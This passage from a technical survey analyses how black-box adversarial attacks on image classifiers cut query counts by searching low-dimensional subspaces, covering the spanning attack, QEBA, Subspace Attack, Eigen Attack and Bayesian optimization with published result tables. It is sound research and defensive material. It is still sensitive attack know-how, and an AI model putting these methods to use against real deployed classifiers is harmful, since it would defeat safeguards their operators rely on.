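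An attack usually uses one subspace for many images, and ρ varies among them. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, analyse the subspace spanned by the k main directions of the victim's gradients across images. If every gradient is scaled to length 1, the share s of their total squared length that lies in this subspace equals the average of ρ², and no other k-dimensional subspace has a higher average. Their theorem shows that the share of images with ρ < α is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If s = 0.9, then ρ is at least 0.5 for at least 86% of images.

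On average, searching this best subspace never takes more queries than searching the full space, because the top k of m directions hold at least k/m of the total. Black-box attackers can't compute the subspace without the victim's gradients, so they have to approximate it using sample images, fixed patterns or surrogate models.

### The price is a larger perturbation

Suppose that the boundary is flat near the original image, so that S changes linearly, and that S must rise by an amount s₀ to reach zero. The shortest way to do this in the full space is to move along g by a distance s₀/‖g‖. A perturbation δ confined to the search space raises S by g·δ, which equals Pg·δ because the rest of g is perpendicular to δ. The best direction is then Pg, and the necessary length is

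s₀ / ‖Pg‖ = (1/ρ) · s₀ / ‖g‖

The smallest successful perturbation in the search space is therefore 1/ρ times as long as the smallest one in the full space. With ρ = 0.5, it is twice as long.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derived this ratio for linear classifiers with any number of classes. It holds separately for each wrong class, so an untargeted attack can sometimes do slightly better by crossing another class's boundary that is farther away but better aligned with the search space.

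For a random subspace, the factor is about √(m/n). Fawzi and colleagues tested this on trained networks, using 1,000 test images per network. For each image, they drew a random subspace and searched for the smallest successful perturbation, both within that subspace and without restriction. The table shows the measured ratio divided by the predicted ratio, with its standard deviation across images.

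| Network and data | n/m = 1/4 | n/m = 1/16 | n/m = 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.02 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

On ImageNet, a perturbation restricted to a random sixteenth of the dimensions must be about 4.1 times as long as one in the full space, while the calculation for a flat boundary predicts 4. Fawzi and colleagues proved a similar result for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, and the permitted curvature shrinks in proportion to n/m. They couldn't measure the curvature of a boundary in so many dimensions, so they looked at two-dimensional slices, which were nearly flat except where the boundaries of different classes met. These results come from older networks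 and don't show that newer or adversarially trained networks have equally flat boundaries.

Under a norm bound, the larger perturbation can make success impossible. Suppose the bound on Euclidean length is 3 and the nearest boundary point is 2 away. An attack in the full space can succeed, but in a search space with ρ = 0.5, the smallest successful perturbation has length 4, so the attack fails no matter how many queries it makes. In general, an attack with bound ε can succeed only on images whose distance to the boundary is at most ρε.

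Dohmatob and colleagues used this to derive bounds on the success rate for two-class models. Let f be the model's output, positive on the side where the attack starts, and let r(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ be the distance to the boundary under a linear approximation of f. If f is convex and ρ never exceeds α, the success rate within ε is at most the share of images with r(x) ≤ αε. This is because a convex function never falls below its linear approximation, so a perturbation of size at most ε in the search space can't lower f by more than αε‖∇f(x)‖.

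Deep networks are generally not convex, so this upper limit isn't guaranteed to hold for them. If the boundary curves towards the image, an attack can succeed where it would fail against a flat boundary. Dohmatob and colleagues also proved lower limits, which don't require convexity. If the gradient changes gradually and ε is small enough, the success rate is at least the share of images with r(x) ≤ αε/2, minus the share on which the gradient is weak and the share on which ρ is below α. Networks with bounded weights and smooth units meet the condition on the gradient. For ReLU networks, they proved a similar result only when the network is very wide and its inner weights are still random. In a test on a fully trained LeNet that separated the digits 0 and 8, the measured success rates stayed above the predicted lower limit.

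The factor 1/ρ applies to Euclidean length, and a limit on the largest pixel change can be much stricter. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, let a white-box attack change only a random subset of values in each image. For norms with p > 1, the success rate depended on the bound ε and the number n of values only through

ε · (n/m)^(1/q),  where 1/p + 1/q = 1

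An attack on a sixteenth of the values needs a bound 4 times as large to keep its success rate if the bound limits Euclidean length, and 16 times as large if it limits the largest pixel change. The factor of 16 follows from assuming a linear loss. Shifting each permitted value by ε then raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries for those values, and a random sixteenth of the entries has about a sixteenth of the total sum.

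In practice, attacks can often use the larger perturbations that a smaller search space requires, because standard classifiers have boundaries very close to most images. Godfrey and colleagues found that the success rate dropped significantly only when the attack could change fewer than about 10% of the values. Dohmatob and colleagues note that SimBA succeeds on over 98.6% of ImageNet images while changing as few as 1,665 random coordinates. A random set of that size captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, so the smallest perturbation that works is about ten times the full-space minimum, which is still small enough to meet SimBA's target.

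The attacker can also avoid the limit by changing the search space during the attack, as SimBA does when it adds finer waves after using up the coarse ones. QEBA loosens the limit slightly even with a fixed search space. Like HopSkipJump, it starts from an image of the wrong class, and part of the initial difference from the original image always remains. The final perturbation can therefore include one direction from outside the search space, and the ρ of the search space with this direction added sets the perturbation's minimum length.

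### Does difficulty grow with the number of dimensions?

Research on zeroth-order optimization, which does not use gradients, offers a more general reason to reduce the search space. Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed methods that evaluate a function along random directions and found that they usually need at most m times more iterations than gradient methods, where m is the number of variables. In the journal version, Nesterov and Spokoiny state the factor for both smooth and nonsmooth convex problems. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spanning attack*, cite such results as the reason for their conjecture that attacks in fewer dimensions need fewer queries.

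Suppose that a smooth function has curvature of at most K in every direction. A step of the best length along its gradient g then improves it by at least ‖g‖²/(2K). For a step along another unit vector u, the guaranteed improvement is only (g·u)²/(2K). This averages ‖g‖²/(2Km) over random directions in the full m-dimensional space, so about m random steps are needed to match one gradient step. If the random directions come from an n-dimensional search space instead, the average is ρ²‖g‖²/(2Kn), and the number of steps falls to about n/ρ². The saving is again a factor of ρ²·m/n, so the break-even condition isn't specific to label-only attacks.

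Nesterov and Spokoiny's result is an upper limit on the number of queries, and some problems need far fewer. It also assumes a convex function, and the loss of a deep network isn't convex in the pixel values. For smooth functions that aren't convex, similar results have the same dimension factor but guarantee only a point where the gradient is small, and the network may still classify that point correctly.

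*Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) replaces the number of variables with an effective dimension:

ED_α = sup over x of Σᵢ σᵢ(∇²f(x))^α,  with α > 0

Here ∇²f is the matrix of second derivatives, and its singular values σᵢ measure how strongly the function curves along m perpendicular directions. (These σᵢ are unrelated to the probe step σ.) If the function has curvature 1 along 100 directions and none along the others, the effective dimension is 100 for every α, even if m is 150,528. If each of the other directions instead has curvature 0.000001, the effective dimension barely changes for α = 1 but rises to about 250 for α = 1/2.

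Curvature can matter more than dimension because a random direction has, on average, only 1/m of the function's total curvature, so the attacker can take a longer step along it. The improvement is then roughly ‖g‖² divided by twice the total curvature, and m cancels out. In the example, about 100 random steps achieve the same improvement as one gradient step, without the attacker having to choose a subspace.

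This advantage doesn't carry over to attacks under a norm bound. The theory covers unconstrained optimization, where long steps carry no penalty. In the example, the 100 random steps add up to a change about 39 times as long as the gradient step, and most of it is in directions that don't help. Choosing a search space with a high ρ saves queries without lengthening the change as much.

Deep networks only partly satisfy the theory's assumptions. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the loss −log p(c* | x) curves only because the network converts scores into probabilities, so with 1,000 classes it can curve along at most 999 directions. But the second derivatives don't exist at the boundaries between pieces, and the definition of effective dimension takes the highest value over the entire input space. A low effective dimension inside each piece therefore suggests that the theory may apply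 to the whole network, but doesn't guarantee it.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) gives a proof that adversarial perturbations are low-rank, meaning that a few independent components suffice to describe them. It contrasts this with earlier attacks, which relied on low-rank structure in the images. Even if a few components suffice for each image's best perturbation, an attacker must still find out which ones. A search space chosen before the first query helps only if it captures enough of the gradient for the image being attacked.

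### How many queries are unavoidable?

The results so far bound the number of queries that particular methods need. A general lower bound has to hold for every possible method, including those that use a perfect model of the data.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies how many queries a perfect attacker, one who finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, needs as a function of the number of inputs to attack. If a perfect attacker needs few queries for a class of models, then a learner needs few training samples to learn robustly within that class. So if robust learning requires many samples, a perfect attacker must need many queries. Real attacks don't have to be perfect, so this leaves open how few queries an attacker could use to succeed on most inputs.

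Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, set a weaker requirement, under which the attacker only has to fool the model on half as many inputs as an attacker with full knowledge of the model could. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true classes and the learning algorithm, but not the training samples. After q label-only queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a perturbation to every input.

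The answers to q yes-or-no questions can take at most 2^q different forms, so the attacker can choose among at most 2^q rules. Suppose that any single rule works for at most a share s of the models that training might have produced. The attacker then succeeds with probability at most 2^q·s, and to succeed with probability 1 − κ needs

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

If s is 2^(−100) and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs about 100 queries. This attacker already knows the data distribution exactly, so estimating the manifold cannot reduce the number of queries below the bound.

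The size of the bound depends on the type of model. In one of Głuch and Urbanke's examples, the two classes lie on parallel line segments in the plane. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training sample has a boundary with many independent local details, and the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of samples. If the classifier's boundary is a straight line, the attacker can locate it approximately with two bisections, regardless of the number of training samples. Both classifiers take two-dimensional inputs, so the dimension of the input space doesn't explain the difference.

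Their other example has two classes on concentric spheres in m dimensions and a small network whose boundary is an ellipsoid. They proved that the number of queries needed is proportional to m for a simplified version, in which the errors fill a single randomly rotated cap of a sphere. They only conjecture that the actual network is at least as hard to attack. They expect about m² queries to be enough, because about m² numbers describe an ellipsoid.

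We can learn little from these bounds about attacks on photographs. They concern rules that must work for many inputs after the queries have ended, whereas HopSkipJump and QEBA query the victim again for each image. Głuch and Urbanke also give a more general bound, which applies if errors are spread fairly evenly over the possible training sets. This bound is the logarithm of η/(3Cδ), where η is the error rate under the best attack, δ is the ordinary error rate, and C, usually at least 1, measures how uneven the errors are. For a classifier that gets 20% of ordinary inputs wrong, the bound is less than one query, even if an attack can fool the classifier on every input.

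## How do linear subspaces reduce queries?

The simplest search space an attacker can choose without seeing the victim model's gradient is a linear subspace, which contains every weighted sum of a fixed set of directions. Researchers have taken these directions from unlabelled photographs, smooth patterns that need no data, and the gradients of surrogate models.

### The span of unlabelled photographs

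The spanning attack by Wang and colleagues starts from a small collection of unlabelled images. The attacker turns them into n perpendicular directions of length 1, e₁ to eₙ, by subtracting from each image its overlap with the earlier ones and rescaling what remains. An existing attack then runs as before, except that it draws its random directions from

u = √(m/n) · Σ_{i=1}^{n} wᵢeᵢ

Here m is the number of values in an image, and the wᵢ are the same kind of random numbers as in the original attack. The factor √(m/n) gives u the same typical length as a random direction in the full space, so the attack can keep its step sizes.

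Suppose that images have four values and the attacker has collected (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The two directions are (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, and the weights (1, −1) give a u proportional to (1, 1, −1, −1). For the loss 2x₁ + x₂ − x₄ from the earlier examples, this search space has half the dimensions but keeps five sixths of the gradient's squared length, so an equally accurate estimate takes 60% as many queries.

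The method works for any attack whose perturbation is a weighted sum of random vectors, including the Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT. An attack that keeps only the sign of each entry leaves the subspace at every step. Wang and colleagues tested the method only with limits on the perturbation's Euclidean length.

They justify the choice of subspace with a theorem about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the most common label among the K training images closest to it. The smallest perturbation that changes this label always lies in the span of the training images. To see why, suppose that x + δ must be closer to a training image x⁺ than to another one, x⁻. Writing out the squared distances and cancelling the common terms gives

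2(x⁻ − x⁺)·δ ≤ ‖x − x⁻‖² − ‖x − x⁺‖²

The perturbation δ appears only in an inner product with a difference of training images. Any part of δ perpendicular to all the training images makes δ longer without changing this product, so the shortest δ has no such part. The same holds for every set of K neighbours the attacker might aim for. Wang and colleagues prove a similar result for support vector machines, where the normal to the boundary is a weighted sum of training images.

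Neither proof covers deep networks, and Wang and colleagues describe finding the conditions under which the result holds for them as an open problem. Even if the result held for deep networks, it would hardly narrow the search on ImageNet. The training set has about 1.3 million images, far more than the 150,528 values in each, so its span is almost certainly the whole space. The attacker also uses only about 1,000 images from outside the training set, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of the gradient those capture. The case for the attack therefore has to come from experiments.

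### What the spanning attack saves

Wang and colleagues added the method to four attacks and ran them untargeted against three ImageNet classifiers. Two of the attacks use the classifier's scores and estimate the gradient from random directions. The random gradient-free attack draws these directions from a normal distribution, while SPSA uses directions whose entries are +1 or −1. The other two attacks use only labels. The researchers built the search space from 1,000 images and limited perturbations to a Euclidean length of 12.27 and attacks to 10,000 queries. Each cell below gives the mean number of queries in the full space and in the subspace, with the medians in brackets.

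| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gradient-free (scores) | 590 → 330 (358 → 205) | 390 → 261 (256 → 154) | 528 → 272 (358 → 154) |
| SPSA (scores) | 585 → 331 (358 → 205) | 386 → 263 (256 → 154) | 553 → 300 (358 → 154) |
| Boundary Attack (labels) | 4,134 → 3,198 (3,291 → 2,570) | 3,467 → 2,973 (2,787 → 2,263) | 3,807 → 3,063 (3,389 → 2,261) |
| Sign-OPT (labels) | 2,392 → 1,053 (2,143 → 647) | 1,665 → 841 (1,450 → 573) | 2,407 → 1,014 (1,864 → 689) |

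The subspace versions reduced the mean number of queries by between 14% and 58% in the 12 comparisons. Wang and colleagues state that the attack typically needs less than half the queries, but the mean fell by more than half in only 2 comparisons, and the median in 5. These figures count only successful attacks, and the success rate never fell. For the Boundary Attack on DenseNet-121, it rose from 67% to 89%. The subspace versions probably also succeeded on harder images, in which case the table understates the saving.

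The label-only rows use 100 images each and the score-based rows use 1,000, so the large savings for Sign-OPT are less certain than the smaller savings in the rows above.

Wang and colleagues then changed the source of the subspace, using the random gradient-free attack on ResNet-50:

| Source of the search space | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full space) | 97.1% | 590 | 358 |
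| ImageNet photographs, all classes | 99.1% | 330 | 205 |
| ImageNet photographs, 50 of 1,000 classes | 99.1% | 317 | 205 |
| Flickr8k photographs | 99.0% | 318 | 205 |
| Random noise images | 96.0% | 654 | 358 |

The choice of photographs hardly mattered, even when they came from Flickr8k, a separate collection of everyday pictures, so an attacker doesn't need images from the victim's own dataset. However, the test used only ordinary photographs, and it doesn't show how well they would work against a classifier of X-rays, for example. The number of images mattered more. Performance improved steadily between 100 and 1,000 images, and about 400 were enough to beat the full space.

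The results for noise images fit the break-even condition. A search space of 1,000 dimensions, 0.66% of the full space, must capture just over 8% of the gradient's length to save any queries. A random subspace of this size captures only about 8%, and the subspace built from photographs evidently captured more.

The noise images did slightly worse than the full space, probably because they require longer perturbations. If the boundary is flat, the smallest perturbation in a random subspace of this size is about 12.3 times as long as the smallest in the full space, so with a limit of 12.27, the attack can succeed only on images within about 1 of the boundary. It still succeeded on 96% of the images, so a search space that captures little of the gradient can be good enough when the classifier is undefended and the limit is large.

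Wang and colleagues also ranked the directions in the span by how much the 1,000 photographs vary along them. Leaving out the top 200 reduced the mean number of queries from 330 to 299, while leaving out the bottom 200 raised it to 354. They interpret this as evidence that adversarial perturbations tend to point away from the data manifold. But the two sets of 800 directions share 600, and the lower-ranked directions are still mixtures of photographs. The test shows that the directions in which photographs vary most aren't the best to search, but it doesn't measure how far the resulting images are from the manifold.

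### Smooth patterns and components of gradients

QEBA, the label-only attack behind the cosine formula, runs HopSkipJump in a smaller search space. Li and colleagues built three versions, each with 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the 150,528 values in an image:

- QEBA-S draws random values on a 56 × 56 grid for each colour channel and enlarges the grid to 224 × 224 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between grid points with weighted averages.
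- QEBA-F draws random strengths for the 56 × 56 coarsest waves of the discrete cosine transform in each colour channel and sets all finer waves to zero.
- QEBA-I uses principal components of gradients. Li and colleagues computed the gradients of five surrogate models for many images, averaged them over the models, and kept the 9,408 directions along which the averages varied most.

The first two need no data. The third describes how classifiers respond to images, unlike the principal components of photographs, which describe how images vary. It approximates the subspace that Dohmatob and colleagues identify as the best fixed one, which is spanned by the main directions of the victim's gradients. The approximation is good only if the surrogates' gradients vary along similar directions to the victim's.

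Li and colleagues attacked two ResNet-18 models, one trained on ImageNet and one they had fine-tuned to recognise 100 people from CelebA. They counted an attack as successful when the mean squared difference between the adversarial and original images fell below a threshold. For colour values between 0 and 1, thresholds of 0.001 and 0.0001 correspond to perturbations of Euclidean length 12.3 and 3.9. The table gives the share of 50 pairs of starting and original images on which each attack succeeded.

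| Dataset and threshold | Queries | HopSkipJump | QEBA-S | QEBA-F | QEBA-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 5,000 | 16% | 40% | 42% | 36% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 10,000 | 50% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 20,000 | 84% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| ImageNet, 0.0001 | 5,000 | 2% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| ImageNet, 0.0001 | 10,000 | 6% | 32% | 30% | 20% |
| ImageNet, 0.0001 | 20,000 | 28% | 70% | 66% | 68% |
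| CelebA, 0.0001 | 5,000 | 76% | 96% | 96% | 90% |
| CelebA, 0.0001 | 10,000 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ImageNet, QEBA with 10,000 queries did about as well at the stricter threshold as HopSkipJump did with 20,000. At the looser threshold, QEBA needed somewhat more than half as many queries as HopSkipJump. Both savings are smaller than the factor of four that the cosine formula predicts for the gradient queries.

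The difference probably comes from how the attack uses the better estimate. Li and colleagues kept the number of probes at 100 per round, so the smaller search space made each estimate about twice as accurate instead of reducing the queries it took. A step of fixed length along the estimate then makes about twice the progress, which would halve the number of rounds.

The gradient components did no better than the smooth patterns, although they required five trained networks. Li and colleagues suggest that 280,000 gradients were too few to find good components in so many dimensions. That figure is unclear, because they say the images came from ImageNet's validation set, which has only 50,000. The gradients of image classifiers may also be mostly smooth, so that coarse waves capture nearly as much of them as the gradient components do. The SimBA comparison described earlier is consistent with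 this, since coarse waves also matched components of surrogate gradients there. Fifty pairs are too few to rank the three versions, since each pair changes the success rate by two percentage points.

### Why random subspaces change so little

In *Subspace Attack*, Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) tried random subspaces, which contained no information, before testing surrogate gradients. They ran the score-based Bandits attack on a wide residual network, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Each image had its own subspace, fixed during the attack. Above about 500 dimensions, the failure rate and the number of queries barely changed. With 2,000 dimensions, about 10% of attacks failed, close to the rate in the full space of 3,072 dimensions.

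Yan and colleagues take the flat curve as evidence that the problem has fewer dimensions than one might suspect. The cosine formula gives a simpler explanation, which is that a random subspace of any size gives about as accurate an estimate as the full space. The curve would therefore be flat even if the gradient had no low-dimensional structure.

This holds only while the number of probes doesn't exceed the number of dimensions n. In a small subspace, the probes soon recover all of the gradient that lies in it, and the cosine then stays at its maximum, the captured share of about √(n/m). That maximum is 0.81 for 2,000 dimensions, 0.40 for 500 and 0.18 for 100. More queries can't raise it, which explains why the attack gets worse in small random subspaces. The experiment shows how much of the gradient an attack can do without, but not which directions to search for it.

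### Searching along surrogate gradients

In the attack that Yan and colleagues then built, the directions come from the gradients of a few surrogate models at the image under attack. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the surrogate models at random and compute the gradient u of its loss at the current image.
2. Query the victim on either side of the running gradient estimate, shifted by a small amount along u and −u, and update the estimate as Bandits does.
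3. Change the image according to the signs of the estimate, as the NES attack does.

The directions change with each image, while QEBA-I uses the same ones for all images. The attack uses the victim's scores to determine whether to move along the surrogate's gradient or against it, and how much weight to give it. A transfer attack would follow that gradient directly.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so a surrogate's gradient beats a random direction if its cosine with the victim's gradient exceeds 0.018. Nearly any competent surrogate should meet this threshold. The harder problem is that five surrogate gradients together may still miss most of the victim's gradient. Yan and colleagues therefore switch off random units in the surrogate before computing its gradient. Each random selection acts as a slightly different network and gives a new direction. With surrogates trained on 2,000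 images, this reduced the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3% and the mean number of queries from 519 to 392.

They compared the attack with Bandits on 1,000 images per dataset, with a budget of 10,000 queries. Each pixel could change by at most 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

| Victim | Mean queries, Bandits → Subspace Attack | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 713 → 392 | 266 → 60 | 1.2% → 0.3% |
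| GDAS, CIFAR-10 | 373 → 250 | 128 → 58 | 0% → 0% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,160 → 555 | 610 → 184 | 1.2% → 0.7% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 887 → 462 | 222 → 96 | 4.2% → 1.1% |
| PNAS-Net, ImageNet | 1,437 → 680 | 552 → 160 | 12.1% → 4.2% |
| SENet, ImageNet | 1,055 → 456 | 300 → 66 | 6.4% → 1.9% |

The mean number of queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 and the median by a factor of 2.2 to 4.5. The median fell more, perhaps because the surrogates guide the attack well on typical images, while some images still take many queries. On ImageNet, the Bandits baseline already exploited smoothness by using coarse tiles, and the surrogates reduced queries further.

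Targeted attacks gained less, with the mean number of queries falling by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.4 on the three CIFAR-10 victims. Yan and colleagues also attacked an Inception v3 adversarially trained on examples from several other networks, and the mean fell from 931 to 607. This test is weaker than it may seem, because Bandits needed hardly more queries for this network than for the undefended one.

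The attacker needs data to train the surrogates that make these savings possible. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained on 2,000 labelled images and the ImageNet surrogates on 75,000, none of them from the victim's training set. When the CIFAR-10 surrogates were trained on the same 50,000 images as the wide residual network, the attack without the random switching-off needed a mean of 59 queries, although 1.4% of attacks failed. A reported saving therefore depends heavily on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim.

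The method performs poorly with little data. Wang and colleagues adapted it to their setting and gave it 1,000 labelled ImageNet images. It succeeded on 58.7% of images against ResNet-50, with a mean of 641 queries. Using the subspace spanned by 1,000 unlabelled images instead raised the success rate to 99.1% and lowered the mean to 330 queries, because a thousand images are enough to span a useful subspace but too few to train a classifier for 1,000 classes.

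### The singular vectors of a pre-trained network

An attacker may be able to download a trained network but have no images to train one. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models*, by Zhou, Cui and colleagues, uses only the inner layers of the downloaded network, so that network need not have the same classes as the victim. Let h(x) be the activations of one of these layers for an image x, and assume that the victim's output is some unknown function of h(x). The victim's gradient is then Jᵀv, where the Jacobian J contains the derivative of each activation with respect to each pixel value, and v is an unknown vector.

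The attacker can compute J exactly. If v is equally likely to point in any direction, the gradient tends to be longest along those input directions that change the activations most. These are the right singular vectors of J with the largest singular values σᵢ. A search space made of the first K has an average squared gradient component of

(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

as a share of the average squared length of the gradient. The attack tries these vectors one after another as SimBA does, and recomputes them after every K.

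With a ResNet-18 supplying the directions, the attack used an average of 383 queries against ResNet-50 on ImageNet, compared with 804 for SimBA with low-frequency waves. Both attacks had a success rate of 98.6%. Part of the saving may come from larger changes to the images, since the perturbations had an average length of 3.62, compared with 3.10 for SimBA. When the surrogate was trained on CIFAR-100 and the victim on CIFAR-10, the average fell from 426 queries to 95, and the perturbations were also shorter.

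The advantage shrank as the two tasks grew less alike. Against a classifier for 1,000 classes that don't occur in ImageNet, the mean number of queries fell only from 891 to 679. For another surrogate, Zhou and colleagues set random parameters to zero in a copy of the victim. With 30% of the parameters zeroed, the attack still needed fewer than half as many queries as SimBA with coarse waves, but with 50% zeroed it needed about 60% more.

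### Bayesian optimization with a few hundred queries

Estimating a gradient may take too many queries if the budget is 1,000 or less. Bayesian optimization instead fits a statistical model to all the answers so far, which predicts the result of any new query along with its uncertainty. The attacker then sends the query with the largest expected improvement. Bayesian optimization works poorly in thousands of dimensions, so it needs a low-dimensional search space.

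*Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2020) applied Bayesian optimization to label-only attacks, with search spaces of at most 972 dimensions. It built perturbations from low-frequency waves when their Euclidean length was limited, and from coarse grids of tiles when the largest pixel change was limited. Every failed query returns −1, so the statistical model can only steer the attack away from failed queries and towards untried parts of the search space. An earlier paper, *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (Shukla, Willmott and colleagues, 2019), used loss values in a version for score-based attacks. According to its abstract, this reduced the number of queries by up to 80% at low query budgets.

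The label-only paper includes a test that separates the effect of the subspace from that of the optimization. The researchers gave Sign-OPT the same kind of coarse waves and compared success rates against ResNet-50 within 1,000 queries:

| Limit on Euclidean length | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT with coarse waves | Bayesian optimization with coarse waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.7% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 24.7% | 29.3% | 37.2% |
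| 20 | 43.5% | 56.0% | 66.7% |

The subspace alone added almost nothing at the strictest limit and 12 percentage points at the loosest, probably because a strict limit rules out many of the longer perturbations that searching in a subspace requires. The kind of subspace also mattered, since Bayesian optimization succeeded on only 33.3% of images at the loosest limit when random vectors replaced the waves.

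Shukla and colleagues report that Bayesian optimization needs 10 to 20 times fewer queries than earlier attacks, but the comparison is uneven. Sign-OPT, an earlier attack, starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it, so it reaches the size limit late in the query budget. Bayesian optimization stays within the limit from the first query, and when it succeeds, it usually does so early. At equal success rates on CIFAR-10, under a limit on the largest pixel change, Sign-OPT needed about five times as many queries as Bayesian optimization.

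### What has followed in 2026

Newer attacks search curved spaces instead of flat ones. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* describes an attack that, like QEBA-I, learns from surrogate gradients, but it trains an autoencoder on them instead of computing principal components. According to the paper, principal components can't capture nonlinear patterns, and computing them takes too much memory for large images. The attacker weights each gradient by a map of the pixels that most affect the surrogate's decision, trains the autoencoder, and then decodes random codes into search directions.

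The paper's proof that perturbations are low-rank assumes that the network is linear around the image. It shows that the smallest perturbation lies in the space spanned by the gradients of the class scores, which has at most as many dimensions as there are classes and differs from image to image. The paper's measurements concern a different property, and a perturbation can have either one without the other. They test whether a perturbation, laid out as a grid of pixels, is a sum of a few simple patterns of rows and columns.

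In a score-based test on ImageNet, the decoder reduced the median perturbation of Bandits from 10.55 to about 4. The researchers measured this after running the attacks until they had nearly converged, so the result can't be converted into a saving in queries. The auxiliary data can consist of as few as 1,000 images and be quite unlike the victim's, such as faces for a classifier of birds. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a label-only attack that cites QEBA, also relies on the geometry of a latent space.

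### The reported savings side by side

Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues surveyed 20 black-box attacks in *Back in Black* (2021) and found that papers often fail to compare a new attack with other leading ones. Papers on linear subspace attacks have the same gap. Zhou and colleagues, for example, left Subspace Attack out of their comparison because it can't handle a surrogate with different classes, although they expected it to be more efficient where both methods apply. The savings below were measured with different baselines, victims and limits, so they don't form a ranking.

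| Attack | Source of the directions | Data or models needed | Dimensions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning attack | Unlabelled photographs | 1,000 images | 1,000 | 14% to 58% fewer queries on average than the same attack in the full space |
| QEBA-S and QEBA-F | Enlarged grids or coarse waves | None | 9,408 | About half the queries of HopSkipJump at the strictest threshold on ImageNet |
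| QEBA-I | Components of surrogate gradients | Five models and a large set of images | 9,408 | No better than QEBA-S and QEBA-F |
| Subspace Attack | Surrogate gradients at the current image | Three to five models, trained on 2,000 to 75,000 labelled images | One direction per round | Mean 1.5 to 2.3 times lower and median 2.2 to 4.5 times lower than Bandits, untargeted |
| Eigen Attack | Singular vectors of a network's Jacobian | One trained network, no images | K, recomputed during the attack | 24% to 78% fewer queries on average than SimBA with coarse waves, untargeted |
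| Label-only Bayesian optimization | Coarse waves or tiles | None | At most 972 | 66.7% success within 1,000 queries, against 43.5% for Sign-OPT, at a limit of 20 |

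## How do autoencoders, GANs and flows reduce queries?

Unlike a linear subspace, a trained decoder can represent a curved surface, so its search directions can change from image to image. Some attacks decode a short code into a perturbation and add it to the original image. Others use the code to represent a whole image and change the code until the victim model misclassifies the decoded image.

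### What a step in the latent space does to the image

Let G be the decoder, z a code of k numbers, and J the decoder's Jacobian at z, which contains the derivative of each of the m pixel values with respect to each number in the code. If g is the gradient of the loss at the image G(z), the chain rule gives Jᵀg as the gradient with respect to the code. A small step of size η along it changes the image by

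G(z + ηJᵀg) − G(z) ≈ η · JJᵀg

An attacker who searches over codes therefore moves the image along JJᵀg instead of g. To see the difference, let a₁, a₂, … be the perpendicular directions in which the decoder can move the image (the left singular vectors of J), and let the singular value sᵢ be the distance the image moves along aᵢ when the code moves by one unit in the matching direction. Then

JJᵀg = Σ sᵢ² (aᵢ·g) aᵢ

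Directions that the decoder can't produce get zero weight, and the others get a weight of sᵢ². If the decoder moves the image three times as far along one direction as along another, the first gets nine times the weight. If every sᵢ equals 1, the result is the projection Pg, and the search is the same as in a linear subspace.

The earlier example loss, 2x₁ + x₂ − x₄, has gradient (2, 1, 0, −1). A decoder that can change only the first two values, with equal weights, moves the image along (2, 1, 0, 0), whose cosine with the gradient is 0.91. If equal latent changes move x₁ three times as far as x₂, the image moves along (18, 1, 0, 0), and the cosine is 0.84. If they move x₂ three times as far as x₁, the direction is (2, 9, 0, 0), and the cosine is 0.58.

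Uneven weights never beat the plain projection when the attacker knows Jᵀg exactly. They can help while the attacker is still estimating it, because a random change to the code moves the image mostly along directions with large sᵢ. Let cᵢ be the cosine between aᵢ and g. If many directions contribute, the squared cosine between such a random change and the gradient averages about

Σ sᵢ²cᵢ² / Σ sᵢ²

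The average is 1/m in the full pixel space, and the decoder saves queries if its weighted average is higher. With equal weights, this is the break-even condition ρ² > k/m. In general, the decoder has to vary most in directions to which the victim responds, so the length of the code doesn't by itself determine whether it saves queries.

### Decoding a perturbation

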